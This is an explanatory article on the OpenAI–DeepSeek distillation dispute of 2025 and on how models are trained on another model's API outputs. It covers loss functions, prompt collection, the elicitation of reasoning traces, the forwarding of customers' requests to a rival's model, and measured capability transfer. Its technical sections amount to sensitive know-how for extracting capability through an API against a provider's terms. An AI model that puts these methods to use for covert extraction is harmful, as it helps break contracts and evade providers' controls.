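# DeepSeek, distillation and the leakage of AI capability through model APIs

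## What OpenAI and Microsoft said about DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. In late January 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, said that DeepSeek might have trained its models on text produced by OpenAI's models. According to press reports, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had seen people with possible ties to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in the autumn of 2024. DeepSeek had just released a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model at a small fraction of the price, and analysts were struggling to explain how.

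### DeepSeek's models and the market fall

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, and the first stage of its training used 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A token is a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. In the company's own tests, published in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

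DeepSeek followed with R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out step-by-step working (a reasoning trace) before its final answer, which helps most with mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released the best-known model of this kind, o1, as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1", and the scores it published were roughly level with o1's. R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On LiveCodeBench, a regularly refreshed set of programming problems, R1 solved 65.9 percent and o1 63.4 percent. Unlike OpenAI, which hid o1's reasoning trace, DeepSeek showed users R1's from the preview version on, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, an earlier DeepLearning.AI article.

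DeepSeek also released R1 with open weights, publishing the trained parameters under a permissive licence so that anyone could download, run and modify the model. OpenAI kept the parameters of o1 and GPT-4o private and sold access through an application programming interface, or API. An API lets a customer's software send a request to a model on the provider's computers and receive text in reply, without the parameters leaving the provider. It is the main way that developers and businesses buy OpenAI's services, as Reuters explained in *Microsoft probing if DeepSeek-linked group improperly obtained OpenAI data, Bloomberg News reports* (2025).

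Such access is metered, meaning the provider counts, logs and charges for the tokens going in and out. When R1 came out, OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens for o1 input and $60 per million for output. DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, according to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. At those rates, a 500-token request with a 2,000-token response cost about 13 cents with o1 and half a cent with R1.

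Investors took about a week to react to DeepSeek's R1 paper, which GBH's *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market* (2025) identifies as the cause of the panic. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17 percent, a loss of $589 billion in market value. AI-related technology stocks as a whole lost almost $1 trillion. Investors feared that the enormous sums going into AI hardware might be unnecessary if a company with weaker chips and a reported training cost of under $6 million could match OpenAI. On the night of the fall, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 "an impressive model" in a post quoted in The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*. He did not mention copying in the post.

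### Distillation and the clause against it

The accusation that followed concerned distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, stores the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. Developers often do this openly, usually to get a small, cheap model that keeps much of a large one's performance. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models and published them, and its licence allows others to do the same with R1's outputs. Some news reports confusingly mentioned those six models alongside the accusation. They are irrelevant to whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs, because their teacher was R1 and the students were open models such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

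OpenAI objects to the use of distillation to build competing models. Clause 2(e) of its *Business terms* (2023), the contract with API customers, forbids them to use the service's output "to develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services". The clause makes exceptions for models that classify or organise data, provided customers do not distribute them, and for fine-tuning the models that OpenAI offers for that purpose inside its own service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, still contain a similar ban.

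The same business contract gives customers ownership of their output. A company that bought and stored a billion tokens of answers would therefore own them, and would break clause 2(e) only if it used them to develop a competitor. A person close to OpenAI made the same distinction to the Financial Times, saying the problem arises when you take the output away "to create your own model for your own purposes". Whether a court would enforce such a clause is a separate question.

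### Who said what

The public accusations began on Tuesday 28 January, when David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave an interview to Fox News. Asked whether DeepSeek had stolen American intellectual property, Sacks said it was "possible". He was much firmer about distillation, saying there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models". He described a student model sending millions of questions to a parent model and learning to mimic its reasoning. *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data*, from 404 Media, quotes this description at length. Sacks offered no evidence and did not say whether he had seen any. In the same interview, he also credited DeepSeek with new ways of making models efficient, as Fox News reported in *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*.

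Nearly everything the public learned about Microsoft's part came from Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), published the same day. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen "individuals they believe may be linked to DeepSeek" taking a large amount of data out through OpenAI's API the previous autumn, and that Microsoft had notified OpenAI. Its sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, said the activity could breach OpenAI's terms of service or could mean that the group had got around OpenAI's limits on how much data a customer may obtain. Microsoft declined to comment. It made no accusation on the record that week, and newspapers got the findings they attributed to it second-hand.

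OpenAI's statements changed over about a day. Its first, a reply to Sacks, said that companies in China "and others" were "constantly trying to distill the models of leading US AI companies". The Associated Press noted in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT?* (2025) that this statement did not name DeepSeek. On Wednesday 29 January the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had seen some evidence of distillation that it suspected was by DeepSeek. OpenAI would not describe the evidence. The Azerbaijani news agency Report republished the article as *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025). The article also included a detail that Bloomberg did not have, from a person with direct knowledge, who said that OpenAI and Microsoft had investigated accounts they believed to be DeepSeek's in 2024 and had blocked them on suspicion of distillation.

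OpenAI put out a second statement later that Wednesday, this time naming DeepSeek. It said it was "aware of and reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share more as it learned more. The full text, which appears in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), begins by stating without qualification that groups in China are working to replicate American models, through distillation and other methods. It hedges only about DeepSeek. Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* makes the same distinction, reporting that OpenAI had seen "some evidence" of distillation by groups based in China and was reviewing indications about DeepSeek in particular. The Financial Times had tied the evidence more closely to DeepSeek, so readers of different outlets could come away with different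 impressions of how sure OpenAI was.

Others made stronger accusations than OpenAI had. At his confirmation hearing that week, Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, accused DeepSeek of misusing American technology and then said of China, "They stole things. They broke in," according to VOA's *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT fuels debate over AI building blocks* (2025). PetaPixel ran the headline *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Took All of its Data Without Consent* (2025). OpenAI and Bloomberg's sources described customers, or people posing as ordinary customers, collecting the replies the API is designed to return. Neither described a break-in or a theft of OpenAI's parameters or training data.

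### Three claims that coverage ran together

On 29 January, SiliconANGLE ran the headline *OpenAI finds DeepSeek used its data to train R1 reasoning model* (2025), but OpenAI had announced no finding, and none of its quoted statements mentioned R1. That headline and many like it combined three claims: that accounts linked to DeepSeek took outputs from OpenAI's models in bulk, that DeepSeek trained its models on those outputs, and that the outputs explain why R1 was so good. Each claim needs different evidence, and someone could accept the first while doubting the other two.

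The public evidence for the bulk collection came mainly from unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg and the Financial Times. Their reports are consistent, since Bloomberg's sources described the activity in the autumn and the Financial Times' source described the investigation and the blocking of accounts. OpenAI gave partial support on the record. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports OpenAI's statement that it had worked with Microsoft to identify attempts at distillation and had revoked the access of accounts that made them. OpenAI did not say whose accounts they were. No one published the number of accounts or requests, the volume of text, the model that answered, or the grounds for connecting the accounts with DeepSeek. The missing grounds are the most serious gap, because Bloomberg reported only that the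 researchers believed the individuals may have had a link to DeepSeek. Still, a provider that meters every token can easily notice unusual volume, and the bulk collection is the claim for which OpenAI and Microsoft would have held direct records.

Training is harder to detect from outside, because a provider's logs end when the reply reaches the customer. As Nolan observed, OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek did with the replies without access to DeepSeek's internal data. The timing is compatible with the accusation, since text collected in the autumn of 2024 could have been used to train V3, released in December, or R1, released in January, though nobody said which model they suspected.

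Many people who tried DeepSeek's model found that it would identify itself as ChatGPT or refer to OpenAI's policies, which gave the public one clue of its own. Gregory Allen, a former US Defense Department official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the Associated Press that the likeliest reason was training on millions of ChatGPT conversations. The AP was more careful, noting that chatbots are prone to making things up. Such phrases can also get into a model innocently. By 2024 the web held a great deal of text written by ChatGPT, and a developer that gathers web pages for training will pick some of it up without opening an OpenAI account. Researchers call this contamination. DeepSeek did not respond to reporters that week, when the Lunar New Year holiday began, but it later gave this explanation for V3's first stage of training in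 an appendix to its paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues.

No one published evidence that OpenAI's outputs account for R1's strength, and OpenAI never claimed that they do. The idea arose because a cheap Chinese model had just embarrassed far richer American companies, and copying was a ready explanation. 404 Media read the accusations as an attempt to provide such an explanation. Sacks came closest to making the claim when he predicted that measures against distillation would "slow down some of these copycat models". Supporting it would require knowing how well R1 would have performed without the outputs, which cannot be determined from account logs.

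Two details from the coverage also count against taking it for granted. First, OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, so a customer in the autumn of 2024 could collect o1's answers but not the working behind them. Nolan thought the step-by-step style of the answers might be enough to help train a rival, which is possible, though she cited no test of it. Second, the expert who found the accusation least surprising, Ritwik Gupta, a doctoral candidate in AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that start-ups and academics commonly train on ChatGPT's outputs because they "get this human feedback step for free". He meant that they avoid the cost of paying people to teach a model how to respond helpfully, which is a different benefit from acquiring the ability to solve competition mathematics.

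All the parties had interests at stake. OpenAI was defending its lead, and it used the same statements to call for closer work with the US government to protect its technology. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Sacks spoke for an administration that wanted American companies to stay ahead. DeepSeek's reputation rested on building strong models with fewer resources, and it did not disclose its training data. Critics also noted that newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI over the material it had trained on. Those lawsuits have no bearing on whether the reported activity on OpenAI's API happened, though they may affect how much sympathy the company deserves.

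At the end of January 2025, there was a fairly credible report of bulk data collection, a suspicion OpenAI had voiced but not documented that DeepSeek had trained on its outputs, and a popular explanation of R1 that no published evidence supported. Of the three, the explanation matters most for policy. Every company that sells a model through an API gives its outputs to customers, and some of those customers are rivals or work for rivals. Capability leakage is the ability a rival's own models gain from this access, beyond what the rival would have reached by then without it. How much leakage, if any, did DeepSeek's use of OpenAI's API produce, and what does the episode show about how much a determined buyer could get?

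## How one model is trained on another's answers

How much a rival can gain through an API depends on what the API returns and how the rival can train on it. Researchers first developed distillation for an easier case, in which the same people own both models and can read every number the teacher model computes, while an API customer usually gets only the text.

### Matching the teacher's full probabilities

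Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They worked at Google, where averaging the predictions of many large networks gave better results than any single network but took too much computation to run for every user. They wanted one small network that behaved like the whole group.

Their networks were classifiers, which give a probability to each label on a fixed list. Ordinary training uses only the correct label for each example. Hinton and colleagues noticed that a trained network's probabilities for the wrong labels are informative too. Given a picture of a BMW, a network assigns a very small probability to "garbage truck", but a far larger one than it assigns to "carrot". These ratios show which things the teacher treats as similar, and a student that learns to reproduce them also learns some of how the teacher generalises.

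A language model works in much the same way, except that its labels are the tokens in its vocabulary and it makes a new choice for every token it writes. Suppose a teacher has read "At sunset the sky turned" and can continue with only three words. It gives "red" a probability of 0.6, "orange" 0.3 and "purple" 0.1. To get these numbers the network first computes a raw score for each word, called a logit, and then applies a formula known as the softmax:

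$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of word $i$, $z_i$ is its logit, and the sum runs over all the words. $T$ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so at $T = 2$ the teacher's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature because probabilities as small as one in a million have almost no effect on training, even when the ratio between them is informative.

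Training then adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far it is from the target. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the distillation loss in its usual modern form, which in the notation used here is:

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\right) - (1-\alpha)\,\log q_y^{(1)}$$

The teacher's probabilities are $p$ and the student's are $q$, both at the temperature in the superscript. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The second term rewards the student for giving a high probability to $y$, the known correct answer. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. A high temperature weakens the first term's effect on the student, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for this.

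Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one that learned from the correct labels alone made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In a further test, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected a setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

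### When the API returns only text

A developer who owns both models can record the teacher's probabilities at every position in a text and apply the loss at each one. Customers of the leading companies generally cannot. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation from text alone, names GPT-5 and Claude as models whose APIs give access only to what they write. The developer therefore treats the teacher's answer as if an expert had written it, and trains the student to make that answer more probable:

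$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the teacher's answer, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $n$ is the length of the answer. The developer averages the loss over all the prompts and answers collected. This loss is the negative log-likelihood, and it no longer includes the teacher's probabilities. Minimising it is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure that companies use with answers written by people.

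The sunset example illustrates how much information is lost when the student is trained on text alone. Suppose the student currently gives "red" 0.2, "orange" 0.3 and "purple" 0.5. At a temperature of 1, a training step moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. The targets are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when the teacher's full distribution is available, but with text alone they are 1 for the word the teacher happened to write and 0 for the others.

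| What the student receives | How often | Push on "red" | Push on "orange" | Push on "purple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | Every time | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| The word "red" | 60% | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| The word "orange" | 30% | −0.2 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| The word "purple" | 10% | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

The three sampled rows, weighted by how often they occur, average to exactly the first row. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by the American AI company Thinking Machines, makes the general point that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same objective. But any one sample can be misleading. In this example, one sample in ten pushes the student towards "purple", to which it already assigns far too high a probability.

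A sampled word conveys at most 1.6 bits of information, because only three words can come up. There are 5,151 ways to divide 100 percentage points among three words, so the full distribution, rounded to the nearest percent, can convey up to 12.3 bits. To estimate the 0.6 probability of "red" to within about one percentage point from samples alone, a customer would have to send the same prompt about 2,400 times. Developers instead collect one or a few answers to each of many different prompts and rely on the student to combine what it learns from similar cases. Having only samples is also less of a handicap when the teacher is nearly certain of the next word, because a single sample then reveals most of the distribution.

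There is also a more practical reason why a rival may not lose much by having only text. Matching probabilities token by token requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, but a company that built its own base model will often have its own vocabulary. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, point out that probability-based losses are difficult to apply when the vocabularies are incompatible. Plain text avoids this problem because the student's software can divide it into the student's own tokens.

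### From prompts to a trained student

The work starts with the prompts, which determine what the student can learn. Chi and colleagues at Microsoft took theirs from a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. *NaturalThoughts* (2025), which used DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher, drew on a pool of 2.8 million questions chosen to require reasoning. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on training data for reasoning models, compared ways of obtaining, filtering and deduplicating questions in mathematics, programming and science.

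A developer who wants one particular skill can write prompts for it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its model, Claude, and gave an approximation of one such prompt. The prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. A single customer might send that, but Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

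Collecting the answers is the simplest step. Chi and colleagues obtained 200,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, each capped at 1,536 tokens, for a total of at most about 307 million tokens. That much text would have cost about $18,000 at OpenAI's January 2025 price for o1 output. Developers may also request several answers to the same question, to get more examples or to choose among them.

Developers then discard the bad replies. When a question has a known answer, the simplest filter keeps every reply that reaches it, although a teacher model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, especially in multiple-choice tests. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) tested whether this matters by comparing the simple filter with examples whose reasoning was checked by hand, on a set of questions about dates. Student models trained with the simple filter did 5 to 11 percent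 better, probably because it kept more examples and the extra quantity outweighed the occasional faulty reasoning. For programming problems, developers can run the code, and for open-ended questions, they can use another model to grade the replies.

Training is the step that takes the least of a developer's attention. In the plain fine-tuning that Chi and colleagues used for comparison, the student went through the 200,000 examples three times in batches of 256, or roughly 2,400 small adjustments. The student must already be able to understand the question and write fluent text, and ideally to follow most of the teacher's steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a strong teacher's reasoning can be too long or complex for a small student to absorb. This is less of a problem for a company such as DeepSeek, which has a very large model of its own.

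### What an API can return

Every API of this kind returns the final text, which shows the student model which answer to give, how to lay it out, when to refuse and what tone to take. But a short reply to a hard problem may contain little of the method used to solve it.

Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it chose and sometimes to the most likely alternatives. These restore part of the distribution that sampling discards. In the sunset example, three log-probabilities would restore all of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that most frontier models do not expose their logits. According to *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), which looked at commercial machine-learning services, mostly classifiers, hiding the logits reduces the risk of copying. But those services usually return probabilities, and a complete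 set of probabilities reveals nearly as much as the logits. This is because the logarithm of each probability equals its logit plus a constant, and adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax's output.

For mathematics and programming, the most useful addition to the final answer is the reasoning trace. Each training example in *NaturalThoughts* consists of a question, the teacher's trace and the final answer, so the student is trained on every intermediate step as well as the conclusion. A provider may withhold the trace, as OpenAI did with o1, or return only a summary. A summary outlines the approach, but the student has to infer the missing steps.

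Customers can try to recover a model's reasoning by asking for it in the ordinary text. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) accused the Chinese technology group Alibaba of adding to every request a fixed instruction that made Claude write its reasoning before the answer. Reasoning obtained this way may differ from what the model actually did, but it can still be good training material if the steps are sound.

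A model acting as an agent carries out a task over many steps using tool calls, which are structured requests for the customer's software to do something, such as run a program or click a button on a web page. The software sends back the result, and the model decides what to do next. The customer's computers therefore hold a complete record of the session, including the model's mistakes and how it recovered from them. A student can learn from this record which action to take in which situation, which a finished answer seldom shows. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) observes that the text mixes the teacher's decisions with its style, and an unfamiliar style makes the examples harder for a small student to learn from.

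### Grading, rewards and test problems

A teacher can be useful even when the student never imitates its answers. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes a teacher that supplies an answer from one that judges the student's answer or predicts token probabilities at each step of it. Judging requires only text, so the developer can send the student's answer to the API with a list of criteria, known as a rubric, and ask for a score.

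Scores like these can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the student produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic said that some of DeepSeek's requests used Claude in this way. The student gets less information from each exchange than it would from a worked answer. Thinking Machines points out that a reward for a whole attempt does not show where a mistake occurred. But the student practises on its own attempts and can find methods that the teacher would not have used.

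Chi and colleagues found a way to get rewards without paying for a grade each time. They trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell GPT-5-Chat's stored answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that the discriminator scored highly. They kept training the discriminator as the student improved so that it could still tell the two apart. All five students they tried did better with this method than with plain fine-tuning on the same 200,000 answers when another OpenAI model graded their output.

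Reinforcement learning also needs a large supply of problems whose answers a computer can check. A strong model can write the problems, reference solutions and tests for checking attempts. Anthropic accused Zhipu, a Chinese developer that trades abroad as Z.ai, of using Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests, and to score training data and clean up reasoning traces. Training on such problems can improve a student model considerably without requiring it to reproduce the teacher's prose.

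### Correcting the student's own attempts

Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers has a weakness that gets worse as answers get longer. The student practises only on text that the teacher began well, but in use it has to continue from its own words. After an early mistake, it may face a situation the teacher never did. Song and Zheng cite an older result on learning by imitation, in which the harm from small errors grows, in the worst case, with the square of the number of steps. Thinking Machines compares this kind of training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner ends up in.

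On-policy distillation deals with the problem by having the student write the answer and the teacher score each token. In the simplest form, a token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student in the sunset example writes "purple", the score is log 0.1 − log 0.5, or about −1.6, and training makes the word less likely. If it writes "red", the score is about +1.1. Thinking Machines gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as pure arithmetic, ignoring the fact that the ice would melt. The scoring penalised the phrases that led the student to this mistake, but not its wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what came before.

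This version requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, which an API does not provide if it reports log-probabilities only for its own replies. The method can also fail with full access to the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that success depends on the two models having compatible ways of thinking and the teacher having abilities the student has not already encountered in training.

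A customer who receives only the teacher's text can still approximate the method. The customer can send the teacher the beginning of the student's attempt and ask it to continue, which produces examples that start from the student's own words. Song and Zheng describe this approach and also count the discriminator of Chi and colleagues as a substitute. The customer can also ask the teacher to find and correct the student's first mistake. These approaches guide the student where it goes wrong, though less precisely than a score for every token would.

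### Answering a rival's customers

Anthropic's September report describes a way to train on another model's answers without writing any prompts, by using customers' requests instead. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, which it said had picked out users of certain coding tools and forwarded their requests. Anthropic said Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model and later replayed the saved conversations through Claude.

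Such a scheme would produce useful training data, because customers bring varied, real problems and their next message often shows whether the last reply worked. The traffic would also look like normal use, since it comes from real customers who do not know which model is answering them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. The forwarded requests passed through its own systems, but it gives little detail about how it knows that the companies kept the replies and trained on them.

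### What the replies do not contain

None of these methods gives the customer the teacher's weights, or trained parameters. Hinton and colleagues argued that a model's knowledge is better thought of as a mapping from inputs to outputs than as a particular set of parameters, which is why copying through an API can work. But the customer sees only the outputs for the prompts it has sent, and has to train another model to fill in the rest of the mapping. Someone who stole the weights could immediately run the original model on any prompt, without paying for API access.

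The provider also keeps its training code, its training data and its record of failed experiments. The teacher's replies may repeat facts from that data, but the customer does not get the full dataset or the rules the provider used to select it. The customer also does not get the provider's chips or the software that coordinates thousands of them. A company that distils from an API still has to supply all of this itself, starting with a base model good enough to learn from the answers.

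A customer can also ask the model to help build what is missing. Anthropic said that Alibaba had used Claude to develop its internal infrastructure and its environments for reinforcement learning. Such help could speed up a rival's research, and it counts as capability leakage even though the rival is not training on Claude's answers. But the code would be Claude's own attempt at the problem, and the rival's engineers would still have to test whether it worked on their hardware.

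## How much ability such training transfers

Estimates of how much a student model gains from training on a teacher model's answers rose sharply between 2023 and 2025. In early experiments, students copied the teacher's style but gained little of its ability. Later experiments used better base models and answers that included the teacher's reasoning, and produced large gains in mathematics and programming, in some cases from about a thousand examples.

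### The 2023 finding that students copied style

By the spring of 2023, several groups had fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers then compared a student's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and judged about 70 percent of the student's answers to be as good or better.

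On standard benchmarks, however, the students did no better than their base models on general knowledge, factual recall or coding, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 percent to 15 after training on the conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. The student did learn ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model wrote a list 13 percent of the time and the trained student 81 percent. Raters who did not check the facts found the confident, well-organised answers convincing.

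In a second experiment in the same paper, however, Gudibande and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, and its score rose from 20 to 27, nearly two-thirds of the way to ChatGPT's. They concluded that copying one skill was feasible but copying a whole model was not, and that a better base model helped far more than extra imitation data. They also wrote that a group could easily mimic the behaviour of another group's model if their base models were equally good.

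The "false promise" finding was therefore about weak base models trained on general chat. By early 2025, open base models had been trained on much more mathematics and code, and some reasoning models, including R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, showed users their reasoning.

### DeepSeek's comparison of imitation with reinforcement learning

The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* contains the best-known test under the new conditions. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on about 800,000 samples generated with R1, with two or three passes through the data and no reinforcement learning. It also trained a separate copy of one of the original models, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B, with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps.

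DeepSeek's main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems for strong secondary-school students. DeepSeek also used LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions. All scores are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's answers | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
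| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Llama 70B, trained on R1's answers | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 14B, trained on R1's answers | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's answers | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, trained on R1's answers | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's answers | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

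On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student that imitated R1 beat its twin by 25.6 points. The twin did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, which scored 50.0. Even the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, though it did much worse than GPT-4o on science and programming.

DeepSeek ran this test on its own models but published the students' weights, so others could check the scores. The *OpenThoughts* project measured the 7-billion-parameter student at 51.3 on AIME, compared with the 55.5 DeepSeek reported. The reinforcement learning result is harder to generalise from because it comes from a single run of one training recipe.

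The comparison also leaves out the cost of producing the teacher. R1's answers were useful because DeepSeek had already trained a 671-billion-parameter model to write them. A rival who buys answers through an API gets the benefit of that work for the price of the tokens. However, DeepSeek's student models had the advantage of learning from R1's complete reasoning traces, which o1 customers did not receive.

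### Gains from about a thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest amount of data that would work. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly mathematical, and got reasoning traces and answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking through an API. They then picked 1,000 questions that were hard, varied and cleanly formatted. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

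The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7 percent (8 problems) to 50.0 percent (15 problems). It reached 56.7 percent when the researchers also stopped it from ending its reasoning early by adding the word "Wait". Gemini scored 60.0 percent. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random gave only 36.7 percent, and training on all 59,000 gave 53.3 percent, one problem more than the 50.0 percent from the selected 1,000.

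In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with 817 examples. They filtered tens of millions of problems down to ones that even strong models often failed, then chose solutions with clear steps and frequent checking. Training on these examples raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's AIME score from 16.5 to 57.1 percent. Some of the solutions came from human experts and the rest from several models, including R1, so this was not a pure test of copying a model.

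The two papers give different starting scores for the same Qwen model, 26.7 and 16.5. Muennighoff and colleagues used one attempt at each problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16. The test has only 30 problems, so a difference of a few points between papers means little, but gains of 23 and 41 points are too large to dismiss for that reason.

These baselines can also be used to estimate how much of the gap to R1 imitation closed in DeepSeek's table. If Qwen2.5-32B started at about 26.7 on AIME, imitation closed about 86 percent of the gap. On GPQA Diamond, where Muennighoff and colleagues measured the untrained model at 49.0, it closed about 58 percent. These estimates are rough because the baselines are for the instruction-following version, while DeepSeek started from the base model. But a smaller share on GPQA makes sense, because that test depends more on specialist knowledge, which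 a model is less likely to learn from another model's worked answers.

### What determines how much a student learns

The student's base model matters most. Ye and colleagues trained two Qwen models with the same architecture and parameter count on the same examples. Qwen2.5, whose first stage of training included better mathematical and programming data, scored 57.1 percent on AIME, while the older Qwen1.5 scored 10.0 percent. A larger student also helps. *s1* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Bespoke-Stratos, an early collection of about 17,000 R1 answers, scored 63.3 percent on AIME. *OpenThoughts* reports 14.3 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version, roughly the same as the underlying Qwen model without that training.

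DeepSeek's base model is almost ten times larger than the largest student in any of these experiments. It could probably have learned from fewer examples than the students needed. It also had less left to learn, so its scores would probably have risen by fewer points.

How much ability transfers also depends on whether the training examples cover the task. *OpenThoughts* reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments, most of them with 31,600 examples and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Models trained on the best programming questions averaged 25 to 28 percent on three coding tests. Those trained on the best mathematics questions averaged about 12 percent, below the 17 percent that the model averaged before training. Training on programming questions helped somewhat with mathematics, raising the average from about 46 to about 50. Using more sources did not help, as the overall average was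 41.3 with programming questions from the two best sources and 36.4 with questions from 16.

A copier therefore has to know which skills it wants and ask about them. This fits the earlier experiments with ChatGPT, where training on thousands of narrow questions improved factual recall more than training on a much larger body of ordinary conversation.

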